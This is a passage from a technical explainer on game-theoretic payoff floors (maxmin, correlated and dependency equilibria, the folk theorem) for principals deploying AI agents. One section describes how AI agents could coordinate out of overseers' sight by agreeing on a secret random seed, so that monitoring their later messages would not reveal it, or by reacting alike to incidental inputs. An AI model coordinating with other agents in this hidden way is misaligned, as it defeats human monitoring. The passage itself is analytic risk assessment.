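A penalty on the opponent for predicting can change the first agent's equilibrium payoff but not its floor. In matching pennies, predicting the draw raises the opponent's payoff from 0 to 1, before the penalty is subtracted. If the penalty is less than 1, the opponent always predicts and the first agent gets −1. If it is more than 1, the opponent never predicts in equilibrium and the first agent gets 0. The floor is still −1, because the opponent could predict anyway and accept a lower payoff. Kovařík and colleagues note that someone deploying an agent against an adversary might obscure its design to make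 analysis harder. In matching pennies, this could raise the agent's equilibrium payoff from −1 to 0, but it would raise the guaranteed payoff only if it made prediction impossible.

Predictability can also help an agent. In one of their examples, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot will either steal the loan or split the profit, giving each of them $20,000. If she walks out, both get nothing. Bob's floor is 0 whether or not Alice can predict the robot, because no outcome pays him less. Without prediction the robot would steal, so Alice walks out and both get 0. If she can pay $2,000 to learn what the robot will do, there is an equilibrium in which she checks 80% of the time and Bob sends a robot that steals 2% of the time. These payoffs imply that Bob expects $20,000 and Alice $17,600. If she can learn only the robot's probabilities, Bob gains by sending one that steals as often as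 she will tolerate, about one time in six. Alice then can't recover the cost of checking, so she walks out in the only equilibrium. Keeping the robot's random draw private therefore prevents a profitable deal, although the same privacy protects an agent in matching pennies.

### Two opponents who may or may not coordinate

In a finite game, an agent's maxmin and minmax values are equal if it has one opponent but can differ if it has two. The equality follows from the minimax theorem, applied as if the opponent's only aim were to hurt the agent.

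Suppose the first agent chooses A or B, and the second and third each choose L or R. The first agent's payoffs are as follows.

| | L, L | L, R | R, L | R, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If the first agent plays A with probability p, its expected payoff is −p when both opponents choose L, −(1 − p) when both choose R, and 0 otherwise. Its worst-case expected payoff is minus the larger of p and 1 − p. This is highest at p = 1/2, so the agent's maxmin value is −1/2.

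For the minmax value, suppose the opponents randomise independently and choose L with probabilities x and y. The first agent loses with probability xy if it plays A and (1 − x)(1 − y) if it plays B. It best-responds by picking the action with the smaller probability of losing, so the opponents want to make that smaller probability as large as possible. The product of the two probabilities is x(1 − x) × y(1 − y), which is at most 1/16 because neither x(1 − x) nor y(1 − y) can exceed 1/4. The smaller probability is therefore at most 1/4, and the opponents reach this by each choosing L half the time. The minmax value is −1/4.

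No Nash equilibrium gives an agent less than its minmax value against independent opponents, so the first agent gets at least −1/4 in every Nash equilibrium of this game. Suppose each opponent gets 1 when the first agent loses and 0 otherwise. The game then has three equilibria. In one, all three agents mix evenly and the first agent gets −1/4. In the other two, the first agent gets 0, either by playing A while both opponents play R or by playing B while both play L. Neither opponent gains by switching alone in these two equilibria, although they could hurt the first agent by switching together.

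The agent can't secure −1/4 by its own choice. If it mixes evenly, its opponents can hold it to −1/2 by both choosing L. They would not do so in equilibrium, because the agent would best-respond with B and lose nothing. Azar, Feige and colleagues (2012), in *Mastering multi-player games*, call the minmax value against independent opponents the "product minimax", and note that a player cannot guarantee it without assumptions about the others' rationality. The product minimax is also harder to calculate than the maxmin value, which a computer can find in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. With three or more players, calculating it is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

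If the opponents share a coin that the first agent cannot see, they can both choose L on heads and R on tails. Whichever action the first agent takes, it loses half the time, so its minmax value falls to −1/2. Azar and colleagues point out that minmax and maxmin are always equal against opponents who can correlate their choices, because the opponents can act as one player.

This play can be a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent expects to gain by deviating from its private recommendation. Suppose a mediator tells both opponents to play L or both to play R, with equal probability, and independently tells the first agent to play A or B with equal probability. The first agent expects −1/2 from either action, so it has no reason to deviate. A hostile opponent told to play L knows that the other will also play L, so it expects 1/2 from complying and 0 from switching to R. The first agent's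 expected payoff equals its maxmin value but is lower than its payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

The coin helps the opponents only if the first agent cannot see it. If the first agent knows that the coin came up heads, it plays B and loses nothing. The opponents then do best to ignore the coin and randomise independently, which again limits the first agent to −1/4. The table compares the cases.

| What the opponents have | Lowest payoff to which they can hold the first agent |
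|---|---|
| Independent draws only | −1/4 |
| A shared draw that the first agent also sees | −1/4 |
| A shared draw hidden from the first agent | −1/2 |
| Advance knowledge of the first agent's draw | −1 |

Opponents gain more from sharing a draw as their number grows. Suppose there are n agents, each with m actions, and the first loses 1 only if every opponent picks the action that matches its own. Opponents with a shared draw can make it lose with probability 1/m, while independent opponents can do so only with probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹. With three actions and four opponents, these probabilities are 1/3 and 1/81. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), which studies teams with a common payoff facing one adversary, gives the same two expressions, whose ratio is mⁿ⁻². It also shows that a team can always convert a correlated strategy into independent ones that secure at least 1/mⁿ⁻² of the correlated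 payoff.

### How AI agents could share a draw

The simplest way for opponents to coordinate is to communicate. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023) notes that a team with enough communication can coordinate all its actions, which turns the game into a two-player zero-sum game. Two AI agents with a private channel could exchange a message before every round. They could also agree once on a secret seed and use it to generate the same sequence of choices from then on, in which case monitoring only their later messages would not reveal the coordination.

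Copies of one model may not need a communication channel to coordinate. Two copies that receive the same input and use the same random seed produce the same output. Even with different seeds, they may respond in the same way to an incidental detail they both see, such as a job number or the time of a request. If the first agent cannot see that detail, or does not know how the copies respond to it, their choices appear to it as if they were coordinated by a shared coin flip that it cannot see.

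But two copies do not automatically correlate their choices. If each copy draws its own random numbers, they choose independently with the same probabilities, and the first agent's minmax value remains −1/4. Correlation can also be partial. Suppose each opponent chooses L half the time and the correlation between their choices is ρ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. Both choose L with probability (1 + ρ)/4 and both choose R with the same probability, so the first agent's expected payoff is −(1 + ρ)/4 from either action.

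This can happen even if the opponents are not hostile. Suppose they gain by matching each other and don't care about the first agent. Following a shared coin is a natural way for them to match, and it lowers the first agent's payoff just as much as if they meant to harm it. A principal that checks only whether other agents have a motive to harm its own agent would miss this risk.

Coordination can also protect an agent. If one controller chose for both the first and second agents, it could have them play A and R, and the first agent would never lose. Azar and colleagues prove more generally that a single controller acting for all the players but one has a joint mixed strategy that guarantees each player it controls at least its product minimax, whatever the remaining player does.

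### Agents that treat their own choice as evidence

So far, an agent considering a switch has taken the others' behaviour as given, but copies of one program might reason differently. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma between two artificial agents with identical source code. Neither can influence the other, but each agent's action is strong evidence of what the other will do. Evidential decision theory takes this evidence into account and recommends the action that indicates the highest expected payoff. If the agents are certain to act alike, each gets 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, so agents following this theory both cooperate. Causal decision theory, in its usual form, considers only what an action causes and recommends defecting.

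Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, built an equilibrium concept on the evidential kind of reasoning. Let p be a joint distribution over two agents' actions. It is a dependency equilibrium if, for each action a that an agent takes with positive probability and every alternative a′,

Σ p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) u(a′, b)

where the sums run over the other agent's actions b, and p(b | a) is the probability of b given that the agent takes a. The same condition must hold for the other agent. In a correlated equilibrium, the right-hand side would use p(b | a), because an agent that departs from its recommendation expects the other to carry on as before. Here it uses p(b | a′), because a different choice would be evidence of different behaviour by the other.

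If an agent never takes a′, the probabilities given a′ are undefined. Spohn therefore defines p as the limit of a sequence of distributions that give every combination of actions positive probability, and compares the limits of the two sides. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) mentions a stricter treatment of these cases, under which some Nash equilibria are not dependency equilibria.

Matching pennies has a dependency equilibrium that pays one agent −1, which is 1 below its maxmin value. Spohn finds that the game's dependency equilibria give each of the two matching outcomes probability x and each of the two differing outcomes probability 1/2 − x, for any x from 0 to 1/2. His version pays the winner 1 and the loser 0. If the loser gets −1 instead, the first agent, which wins when the sides match, has an expected payoff of 4x − 1. At x = 1/4 the choices are independent and it gets 0.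 At x = 0 the agents always choose opposite sides and it gets −1. The first agent then takes heads as a sign that the second will play tails, and tails as a sign that the second will play heads, so it expects −1 from either action.

In a dependency equilibrium, each agent still gets at least its pure floor, the most it can guarantee with a single action. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus prove this in a later manuscript, also called *Dependency Equilibria*. That action yields at least the pure floor whatever the others do, so its conditional expected payoff is at least that high, whatever the agent thinks the action indicates about their choices. The actions the agent actually takes must have conditional expected payoffs at least as high.

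Their example of a game with a bad equilibrium is Hi-Lo, in which two agents get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and 0 if their choices differ. If each agent treats its own choice as evidence that the other will choose the opposite, it expects 0 from either option, and both agents can get 0 in a dependency equilibrium. An agent that used a private random draw to choose the first option with probability 1/3 would secure an expected payoff of 2/3.

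The mixed floor fails in these examples because the definition compares only single actions, so the agent never considers a private draw whose result is unrelated to the other agent's choice. Suppose matching pennies includes a third action for the first agent, "let a private fair coin decide". This action has an expected payoff of 0 whichever side the second agent chooses, so the pure floor of the enlarged game is 0. Every dependency equilibrium then gives the first agent at least 0, by the result of Spohn and colleagues. Evidential reasoning is therefore compatible with the mixed floor if the agent has private randomness and counts using it among its options.

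Two identical programs that always choose the same side in matching pennies correspond to x = 1/2, where the agent that wants the choices to differ gets −1. To get more than −1, that agent needs a random draw that its copy does not share.

Spohn concedes that dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", since agents that choose simultaneously cannot influence each other. He replies that two choices can be correlated because they have a common cause, such as a shared history that shaped both agents' beliefs and desires. For copies of one program, the code is an obvious common cause. Critics can answer that if an agent notices it is about to choose heads, and knows that the other will therefore choose tails, it should switch to tails. The disagreement is over whether the correlation would survive the switch. The agent would win by switching if the other's choice stayed the same, but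 it would lose again if whatever produced the switch also changed the other's choice. Treutlein's model is theoretical and does not measure how closely the choices of real AI systems are linked.

### Games with infinitely many actions

The minimax theorem covers every finite two-player zero-sum game, but some infinite ones have different maxmin and minmax values. Suppose two agents each name a whole number, and the one with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whatever probabilities an agent uses, its opponent can name a number so large that the agent almost always loses, so the agent's maxmin value is −1. If the agent knew its opponent's probabilities, it could name such a number itself and get as close to 1 as it liked, so its minmax value is 1. The game has no equilibrium, because each agent would always want to name a larger number than the other.

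The gap can also arise when actions are confined to a bounded range. In 1957 Sion and Wolfe described a zero-sum game in which each player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the payoff jumps at certain combinations. The first player's maxmin value is 1/3 and its minmax value is 3/7. The game has no equilibrium, because one would have to pay the first player at least 3/7, since that player best-responds, and at most 1/3, since the opponent does too. Agents that bid in whole cents up to a fixed budget have finitely many actions, so their games do not have this problem.

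## Why an equilibrium strategy does not itself guarantee the floor

The theorem concerns a strategy profile. If all the agents are in equilibrium, each gets at least its maxmin value, but an agent that plays its own part of an equilibrium while the others do something else has no such assurance. If s*ᵢ is agent i's strategy in an equilibrium s*, then

uᵢ(s*) ≥ vᵢ ≥ min over a₋ᵢ of uᵢ(s*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

The first inequality is the theorem. The second holds because vᵢ is the most any strategy can guarantee, and it is an equality only if s*ᵢ is a maxmin strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is a maxmin strategy, so an agent can compute its part of an equilibrium and be guaranteed the floor against any opponent. In other games, an equilibrium strategy may guarantee much less than the floor.

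### Aumann's game

In 1985 Aumann published a game in which each agent can secure its equilibrium payoff, but not by playing its equilibrium strategy. *Competitive Safety Analysis* (Tennenholtz, 2011) gives the payoffs as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| Bottom | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because in every cell one of the agents would gain by switching. In the only equilibrium, each agent plays each of its actions half the time and has an expected payoff of 3. The next table holds the row agent's strategy fixed and lets the column agent choose any strategy.

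| Row agent's strategy | Payoff against left | Payoff against right | Payoff it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: top with probability 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Maxmin: top with probability 3/4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The row agent's floor is therefore 3, the same as its equilibrium payoff, but its equilibrium strategy secures only 2. The same is true of the column agent, which can secure 3 by playing left with probability 1/4.

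An equilibrium mixture protects its user poorly because the other agent's payoffs determine its probabilities. The row agent plays top with probability 1/2 because that makes the column agent indifferent between left and right. If the column agent's payoff at top and left rose from 6 to 14, the row agent's equilibrium probability of playing top would fall to 1/4, and the strategy would then secure only 1. The row agent's maxmin strategy would still be to play top with probability 3/4, which secures 3, because its own payoffs are unchanged.

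The row agent gets 3 in equilibrium because the column agent plays left half the time, which gives the row agent 3 whether it plays top or bottom. If the column agent changes how often it plays left, the row agent's equilibrium strategy can give it less than its floor.

### When agents follow different equilibria

An agent can also fall below its floor when every agent plays an equilibrium strategy. In Chicken, if each agent follows the pure equilibrium in which it goes and the other yields, they collide and both get 0, although each could have secured 1 by yielding. Neither agent has miscalculated, since going is part of an equilibrium, but their strategies come from different equilibria.

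This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game, where any two equilibrium strategies fit together and pay each agent the value of the game.

Agents that sometimes mismatch can still average at least their floor. If each agent in Chicken picks one of the two pure equilibria at random, each averages 1.5, as in the mixed equilibrium. In the earlier Battle of the Sexes game, where a match pays 8 or 10 and a mismatch pays 0, agents that pick at random average 4.5, just above their floor of 40/9. More generally, suppose an agent has only two actions and gets a or c from the two ways of matching and 0 otherwise. If it and its opponent both pick at random, it averages (a + c)/4. This is at least its floor, ac/(a + c), because (a + c)² is at least 4ac.

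Agents who choose between two equilibria at random can average less than the floor when they also have a safe action that neither equilibrium uses. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give a game with two equilibria and five actions for each player. One equilibrium pays the players 4 and 2, and the other pays them 3 and 5. If the players follow different equilibria, both get 0, so players who choose between the two at random average 1.75 each. Each has another action that guarantees at least 2, and if both take it they get 3 and 12.

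Even careful agents can end up with mismatched strategies. Ganzfried points out in *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) that an opponent may look irrational only because it has computed a different equilibrium or an approximate one. This is hardly irrational, since equilibria are hard to compute and a game may have many. The same problem can arise when developers train agents separately. Each agent may be trained to equilibrium against copies of itself, and the agents may then first meet in deployment with incompatible habits about who yields.

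### The dispute over unprofitable games

John Harsanyi, who studied games like Aumann's in the 1960s, called a game unprofitable if the players can secure their equilibrium payoffs with maxmin strategies that differ from their equilibrium strategies. In one of his examples, the first player's equilibrium payoff is 1.5, and its maxmin strategy guarantees that amount. Its equilibrium strategy can yield only 0.4 if the other player departs from equilibrium. Harsanyi concluded that rational players should use their maxmin strategies in these games.

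Aumann and Maschler discussed a game of this kind in *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* (1972). According to Ismail's *Maximin equilibrium* (2014), they wrote that they did not know what to recommend but that maxmin strategies seemed preferable. Hargreaves Heap and Seven quote a firmer statement by Aumann from 1985, that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies."

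In Aumann's game, a row agent that expects equilibrium play from its opponent gets 3 from every strategy, so it has no reason to prefer its equilibrium mixture. Its maxmin mixture gives it 3 whatever the opponent does, which is the case for playing maxmin instead.

The argument against recommending maxmin strategies to both agents is that each has a reason to deviate if it expects the other to comply. Suppose each agent in Aumann's game believes the other will play its maxmin strategy. The row agent then plays top, because its expected payoff is 3.5 from top and 1.5 from bottom. The column agent plays left, because its expected payoff is 4.5 from left and 2.5 from right. The column agent ends up with 6 and the row agent with 2, which is below the row agent's floor.

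A defender of maxmin play can answer that the row agent fell below its floor by leaving its maxmin strategy, and would have received 3 by staying. The instability counts against maxmin as a prediction of what everyone will do, but less so as advice to a principal who controls one agent and doesn't know how the others will behave, because that principal's guarantee holds whether or not anyone else follows the advice.

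### How one added action can remove the guarantee

Ismail raises a different difficulty, which also affects the advice. He starts from an unprofitable game in which each player chooses a or b. The row player's equilibrium payoff is 3 and the column player's is 4, and each can secure that amount with a maxmin strategy. He adds a third action, "trick", for both players. A player who uses it gets 0, and the other player loses a small amount, here 0.1, unless they use it too.

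| | a | b | Trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5, 1 | 1, 5 | −0.1, 0 |
| b | 1, 13 | 5, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Trick | 0, −0.1 | 0, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

Adding the action trick lowers the row player's floor from 3 to 0 and the column player's from 4 to 0, because either opponent might play it. Each player's only maxmin strategy is then to play trick. The original equilibrium is still an equilibrium, since a player who switched from it to trick would get 0 instead of 3 or 4. Ismail argues that the case for maxmin play, which looked strong in the smaller game, disappears when the game gains an action that no player would want to use against the old equilibrium.

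However, the enlarged game also has new equilibria. In one, both players choose trick, because neither can get more than 0 against it. In another, both mix all three actions and again expect 0. The lower floor therefore accurately reflects the worst equilibrium, but it poorly describes the original one, which still exists and still gives the players 3 and 4. A principal faces a similar choice when its agents share a service that any user could disrupt, though doing so would also harm that user. The principal can plan for a disruption that would benefit nobody, or it can rely on the other agents not to cause one.

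### What people do in such games

Experiments with human players do not settle the dispute. In *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, Morgan and Sefton (2002) had subjects play two unprofitable games that differed in how risky the equilibrium strategy was. Neither equilibrium nor maxmin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. The results supported doubts about equilibrium, but subjects did not turn to maxmin play instead, and they did not settle on either strategy as the experiment went on. The relative performance of the two concepts depended on how risky the equilibrium strategy was.

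In those games, an observer sees a player's actions but not the probabilities used to choose them. A later experiment, *Mixed strategies in an unprofitable game*, had subjects choose the probabilities directly in a game with two actions per player. Their choices were again far from both the equilibrium and the maxmin mixtures. Quantal response equilibrium, the model of noisy choice described earlier, predicted the average choices well.

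An agent that plays such a game against people would therefore be unwise to assume that they will play the equilibrium mixture its own equilibrium payoff depends on.

### When mutual maxmin play pays more than equilibrium

In an unprofitable game, maxmin play only matches the equilibrium payoff. In other games it gives both players strictly more, as in the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors described earlier. Hargreaves Heap and Seven give another example and compare how each kind of player fares against the other. The table gives the row player's payoffs. The game is symmetric, so the column player's payoffs are the mirror image.

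| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| z | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In the only equilibrium, each player plays x with probability 1/2, y with probability 1/4 and z with probability 1/4. The maxmin strategy never plays x, and plays y with probability 5/8 and z with probability 3/8. The payoffs to a player of each type are as follows.

| Player's strategy | Against an equilibrium player | Against a maxmin player | Worst case |
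|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 5.75 | 5.625 | 2.5 |
| Maxmin | 5.75 | 6.125 | 5.5 |

In this game the maxmin player does at least as well as the equilibrium player against an equilibrium opponent, and better against a maxmin opponent. Hargreaves Heap and Seven use the example to challenge the evolutionary argument, associated with the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, that competition weeds out any rule other than payoff maximisation. If players follow fixed rules and meet at random in this game, the maxmin rule spreads at the expense of the equilibrium rule.

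Maxmin play is still unstable among players who can think about what the other will do. A player who expected the other to play the maxmin mixture would switch to y and earn 7.625. The switch would also raise the other player's payoff from 6.125 to 6.5. If both switched to y, each would get 8, but either could then move to x and get 9, leaving the other with 4, which is below the floor of 5.5.

Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that when each player has only two actions, mutual maxmin play can't be strictly better for both players than every equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, mutual yielding gives each agent 2, which is more than the mixed equilibrium gives, but in each pure equilibrium the agent that doesn't yield gets 3. With a third action, mutual maxmin play can be strictly better for both players than every equilibrium, but it isn't in general. Games in which some equilibrium is strictly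 better for both players than any maxmin profile also keep that property under small changes in the payoffs. When they compared the two rules across all symmetric games with three actions and ranked outcomes, neither did better overall.

### Strategies that secure most of an equilibrium payoff

If a maxmin strategy secures as much as an equilibrium pays, or nearly as much, a principal gives up little by choosing it. Tennenholtz asks how often this is so. He proves that it is exactly so for an agent in a two-player game with two actions each under three conditions:

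- No action is dominated, meaning that no action is at least as good as another against everything the opponent might do and sometimes better.
- Against any given action of the opponent, the agent's two actions never pay the same, and the same holds for the opponent.
- The agent's maxmin strategy uses both of its actions.

The agent's maxmin value then equals its payoff in an equilibrium where both agents mix. To see why, write the agent's payoffs as a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. The opponent's equilibrium mixture makes the two rows equally good for the agent. The agent's maxmin mixture makes its payoff the same in both columns. Solving for either mixture gives the same payoff,

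(ad − bc)/(a − b − c + d)

which is 3 in Aumann's game. The opponent's equilibrium mixture is also the one that holds the agent to its minmax value, though the opponent chooses it for its own reasons.

The third condition is necessary. Tennenholtz gives a game in which the row agent's payoffs are 100 and 40 in the top row and 60 and 50 in the bottom row. The agent's maxmin strategy is always to play bottom, which guarantees it 50. The only equilibrium is mixed and gives the agent an expected payoff of 52. The agent could get at most 50 against an opponent that always chose the second column, but in equilibrium the opponent chooses that column only 80% of the time.

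Tennenholtz's main application is network traffic. Two agents each send a message along one of two lines. The fast line is worth 9 to an agent that has it to itself and the slow line 7.2, and sharing a line halves its value. In the mixed equilibrium, each agent takes the fast line with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 6. Taking it with probability 4/9 guarantees an expected payoff of 6 whatever the other agent does, while the equilibrium strategy guarantees only 5.4. The game also has two pure equilibria, in which the agents take different lines and receive 9 and 7.2, so the guaranteed 6 equals the equilibrium payoff only in the mixed equilibrium.

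With many agents, a maxmin strategy may guarantee less than the equilibrium payoff. Tennenholtz measures this shortfall by calling a strategy C-competitive if it guarantees at least 1/C of the agent's lowest equilibrium payoff as the number of agents grows. When there are two lines and the slower is at least half as fast as the other, he finds a 9/8-competitive strategy, which guarantees at least 8/9 of that payoff.

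The following example is the worst case for the bound. Suppose 300 agents share a fast line worth 300 and a slow line worth 150, and the users of each line divide its value equally. In equilibrium, 200 agents take the fast line and 100 take the slow one, and everyone gets 1.5. The safe strategy is to take the fast line with probability 1/3 and the slow line with probability 2/3. An agent using it does worst when the others split evenly, with about 150 on each line. The fast line then gives each user 2 and the slow line gives each user 1, so the agent averages about 1.33, which is 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff. The loss is smaller when the lines are closer in speed, and there is none when their speeds are equal. However slow the slow line is, an agent can still secure three quarters of the equilibrium payoff by always taking the fast line if the slow one is less than a third as fast.

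The results are less favourable in a first-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Tennenholtz assumes that bidders' valuations are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them. A bidder can then secure at least 1/e (about 37%) of its equilibrium payoff, and half when there are two bidders. Although the game is not zero-sum, the equilibrium bid is also the maxmin bid, so a bidder who follows the equilibrium still guarantees itself the maxmin payoff.

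Features of a game that don't affect its equilibria can also change how much of an equilibrium payoff an agent can guarantee. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that for any equilibrium of a two-player game, side payments that depend only on the opponent's action can make each player's floor equal to its original payoff in that equilibrium. In Chicken, suppose an operator charges each agent 0.5 when the other yields and pays it 0.5 when the other goes. Yielding now gives a payoff of 1.5 whatever the other agent does. The mixed equilibrium is unchanged, and its payoff is still 1.5 because the charge and the payment cancel on average. But each agent can now guarantee that payoff by yielding.

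### Opponents that are hostile some of the time

Tennenholtz's strategies guard against any behaviour, whereas Ganzfried lets a principal state how likely it thinks hostile behaviour is. In a safe equilibrium, each opponent minimises the agent's payoff with probability ε and best-responds with probability 1 − ε, and the agent best-responds to this combination. This is a Nash equilibrium when ε = 0, and in a two-player game the agent plays a maxmin strategy when ε = 1. Ganzfried proves that every finite game has a safe equilibrium for every ε, but when ε is below 1, finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

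His example is a dangerous version of Chicken. Each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, while the maxmin strategy is always to swerve. The equilibrium mixture remains a safe-equilibrium strategy until ε reaches 0.1, when the maxmin strategy replaces it.

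The switch comes at that point because a driver is indifferent between swerving and going straight only when the other goes straight 10% of the time. A hostile opponent always goes straight. If the opponent is hostile 4% of the time, it can go straight another 6% of the time when acting rationally, which keeps the total at 10% and leaves the driver indifferent. If it is hostile more than 10% of the time, it goes straight too often for indifference whatever it does otherwise, so swerving is better. When collisions are less severe, the switch comes at a higher ε. For the two software agents sharing a machine, it comes at ε = 0.5, because each goes half the time in their mixed equilibrium.

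The best strategy can also lie between the Nash and maxmin strategies. Ganzfried finds that in a game where a defender guards one of three targets, the defender's safe-equilibrium strategy differs from both when ε is between about 0.31 and 0.57.

In a safe equilibrium, the agent's expected payoff is at least its floor, because the agent best-responds to the mixture of hostile and rational play. But its strategy need not secure the floor if the estimate of ε is wrong. In Ganzfried's Chicken with ε = 0.05, there is also a safe equilibrium in which the driver always goes straight and the opponent swerves unless it is hostile. The driver's expected payoff is 0.45, but its strategy guarantees only −10, which is below its floor of −1. The game still has several safe equilibria, so two drivers may also each pick one in which the other swerves, and both go straight.

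### Agreements that withstand profitable departures

The trick action lowers the floor because the maxmin calculation includes moves that would hurt the agent that makes them. In *One for all, all for one*, Ismail (2020) removes such moves from the worst case. He supposes that the agents tacitly agree on a strategy profile. An agent's value from the agreement is the lowest payoff it could get by keeping to it while each of the others either does the same or makes a change that would be profitable if nobody else deviated. An agreement meets his optimin criterion if no other agreement raises one agent's value without lowering another's.

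In the trick game, neither player can gain by departing from the original equilibrium, so an agreement to play it is worth the full 3 to the row player and 4 to the column player, even though both floors are 0. An agreement to play the smaller game's maxmin strategies is worth less, because the column player can gain by mixing trick with a. If it plays a with probability 0.6 and trick with probability 0.4, it gets 4.2 instead of 4, and the row player gets 1.76.

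Ismail's main example shows a larger gain. Each agent chooses A, B or C, and the game is symmetric. The table gives the row agent's payoffs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 105 | 95 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 210 | 5 |

Every single action has a worst case of 0, and mixing raises the floor only to about 4.8. In the only Nash equilibrium, both agents play C and get 5 each. Suppose they instead agree to both play A. The column agent could gain by switching to B, but the row agent would still get 100. The column agent could hurt the row agent by switching to C, but would get 0 itself. If agents can switch only to single actions, as Ismail assumes in this example, each therefore gets at least 100 as long as the other breaks the agreement only when it gains by doing so. If they can also mix, this minimum falls to about 95, because an agent could combine B with a little C and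 still gain.

The 100 is secure only if each agent, when considering a departure, assumes that the other will keep the agreement. The row agent also gains by departing, since B gives it 105 against A. A column agent that expects this will move to C, which gives it 210 against B. If the row agent has kept the agreement and played A, it gets 0. The optimin value therefore depends on what the agents believe about each other, whereas the maxmin value holds whatever the opponent believes. The optimin value may suit agents whose principals can check or certify that they follow the rule "do not harm yourself to harm others", and who do not expect the first departure to provoke a second.

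### Equilibria that tolerate faulty agents

Engineers usually design distributed systems to tolerate up to a set number of machine failures, without assigning a probability to failure. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern brought this idea into game theory. They call a strategy profile t-immune if no deviation by up to t agents can lower the payoff of any agent that keeps to its strategy. They combine this with the condition that no group of up to k agents can gain by deviating together.

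Suppose five agents that share a cluster vote on which of two servers is working, and each of them knows the answer. Each gets 2 if the majority is right and another 1 if its own vote is right. Voting correctly is the best response to anything the others do, and when all five do so, each gets 3. If two agents malfunction and vote wrongly, the other three still form a majority and get 3. If three malfunction, an agent that votes correctly gets 1, which is also its floor because the other four might all vote wrongly. The equilibrium is 2-immune, so a principal that is confident at most two agents will malfunction can count on a payoff of 3, three times the floor.

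The payoff an immune equilibrium can offer depends on how many faults it must tolerate. If it must withstand arbitrary behaviour by all the other agents, each agent's strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff by itself. No strategy guarantees more than the maxmin value, and no equilibrium pays less, so the equilibrium payoff must equal the floor and the strategy must be a maxmin strategy. An agent can therefore expect more than its floor from an equilibrium only if it relies on at least one other agent's behaviour. In a two-agent game, tolerating one fault already means withstanding arbitrary behaviour by every other agent. Chicken therefore has no 1-immune equilibrium, because each of its three equilibria pays at least one agent more than its floor of 1.

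## Threats, repeated interaction and programs that read each other

When agents meet repeatedly, each can base its behaviour on what the others did before. An agent that would gain by cheating in a single encounter may then cooperate, because it expects cheating to lose it more later than it gains now. One agent can also use the threat of punishment to extort another. In both cases, no punishment can hold an agent's average payoff below its maxmin payoff if the agent plays its maxmin strategy.

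### The folk theorem

In a repeated game, the agents play the same game round after round and see what everyone did in earlier rounds. Payoffs in later rounds count for less. Each round's payoff has δ times the weight of the one before, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. It can represent impatience or the probability that there will be another round. If an agent gets u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, its average payoff is

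(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

The factor 1 − δ puts the result on the scale of a single round, so an agent that gets 3 in every round averages 3.

An agent in a repeated game can play its maxmin strategy in every round, which secures at least vᵢ each time whatever the others do. Every equilibrium of the repeated game therefore gives it an average of at least vᵢ. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the bound using the minmax value, which equals vᵢ when there are two agents.

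The folk theorem is nearly the converse. A set of payoffs, one for each agent, is feasible if some mixture of joint actions produces it on average. For any feasible payoffs that give every agent more than its minmax value, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs, provided the agents are patient enough.

The proof uses a simple threat. The agents follow a pattern of play that produces the chosen payoffs. If one of them departs from it, the others hold that agent to its minmax value for ever. Suppose the pattern repeats one joint action that pays an agent v, the agent's best departure would pay b in that round, and its minmax value is m. Departing then gives it at most (1 − δ)b + δm on average, so it has no reason to depart if

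δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − m)

Because v is greater than m, the right-hand side is below 1, and a sufficiently patient agent meets the condition.

In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other agent gets 0. Each agent's maxmin payoff is 1. For mutual cooperation, v is 3, b is 4 and m is 1, so cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome when δ is at least 1/3. No equilibrium gives an agent 0, however patient the agents are, because an agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting in every round.

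Many unequal outcomes can also be equilibria. Suppose the second agent always cooperates while the first alternates between cooperating and defecting, and any deviation triggers permanent mutual defection. The payoffs approach 3.5 and 1.5 as δ approaches 1, and the pattern is an equilibrium once δ is at least about 0.77. The second agent accepts this because refusing would soon leave it with 1 per round. Reversing the roles also gives an equilibrium. With patient agents, an equilibrium can give either agent any payoff between 1 and about 3.67, and the folk theorem gives no reason to expect one of these payoffs over another.

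### An action that only does harm

In the next version of the game, both agents have a third action, "harm". If one agent plays it, the other gets −5 whatever it does. The agent that plays it gets −1, or −5 if both play it. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
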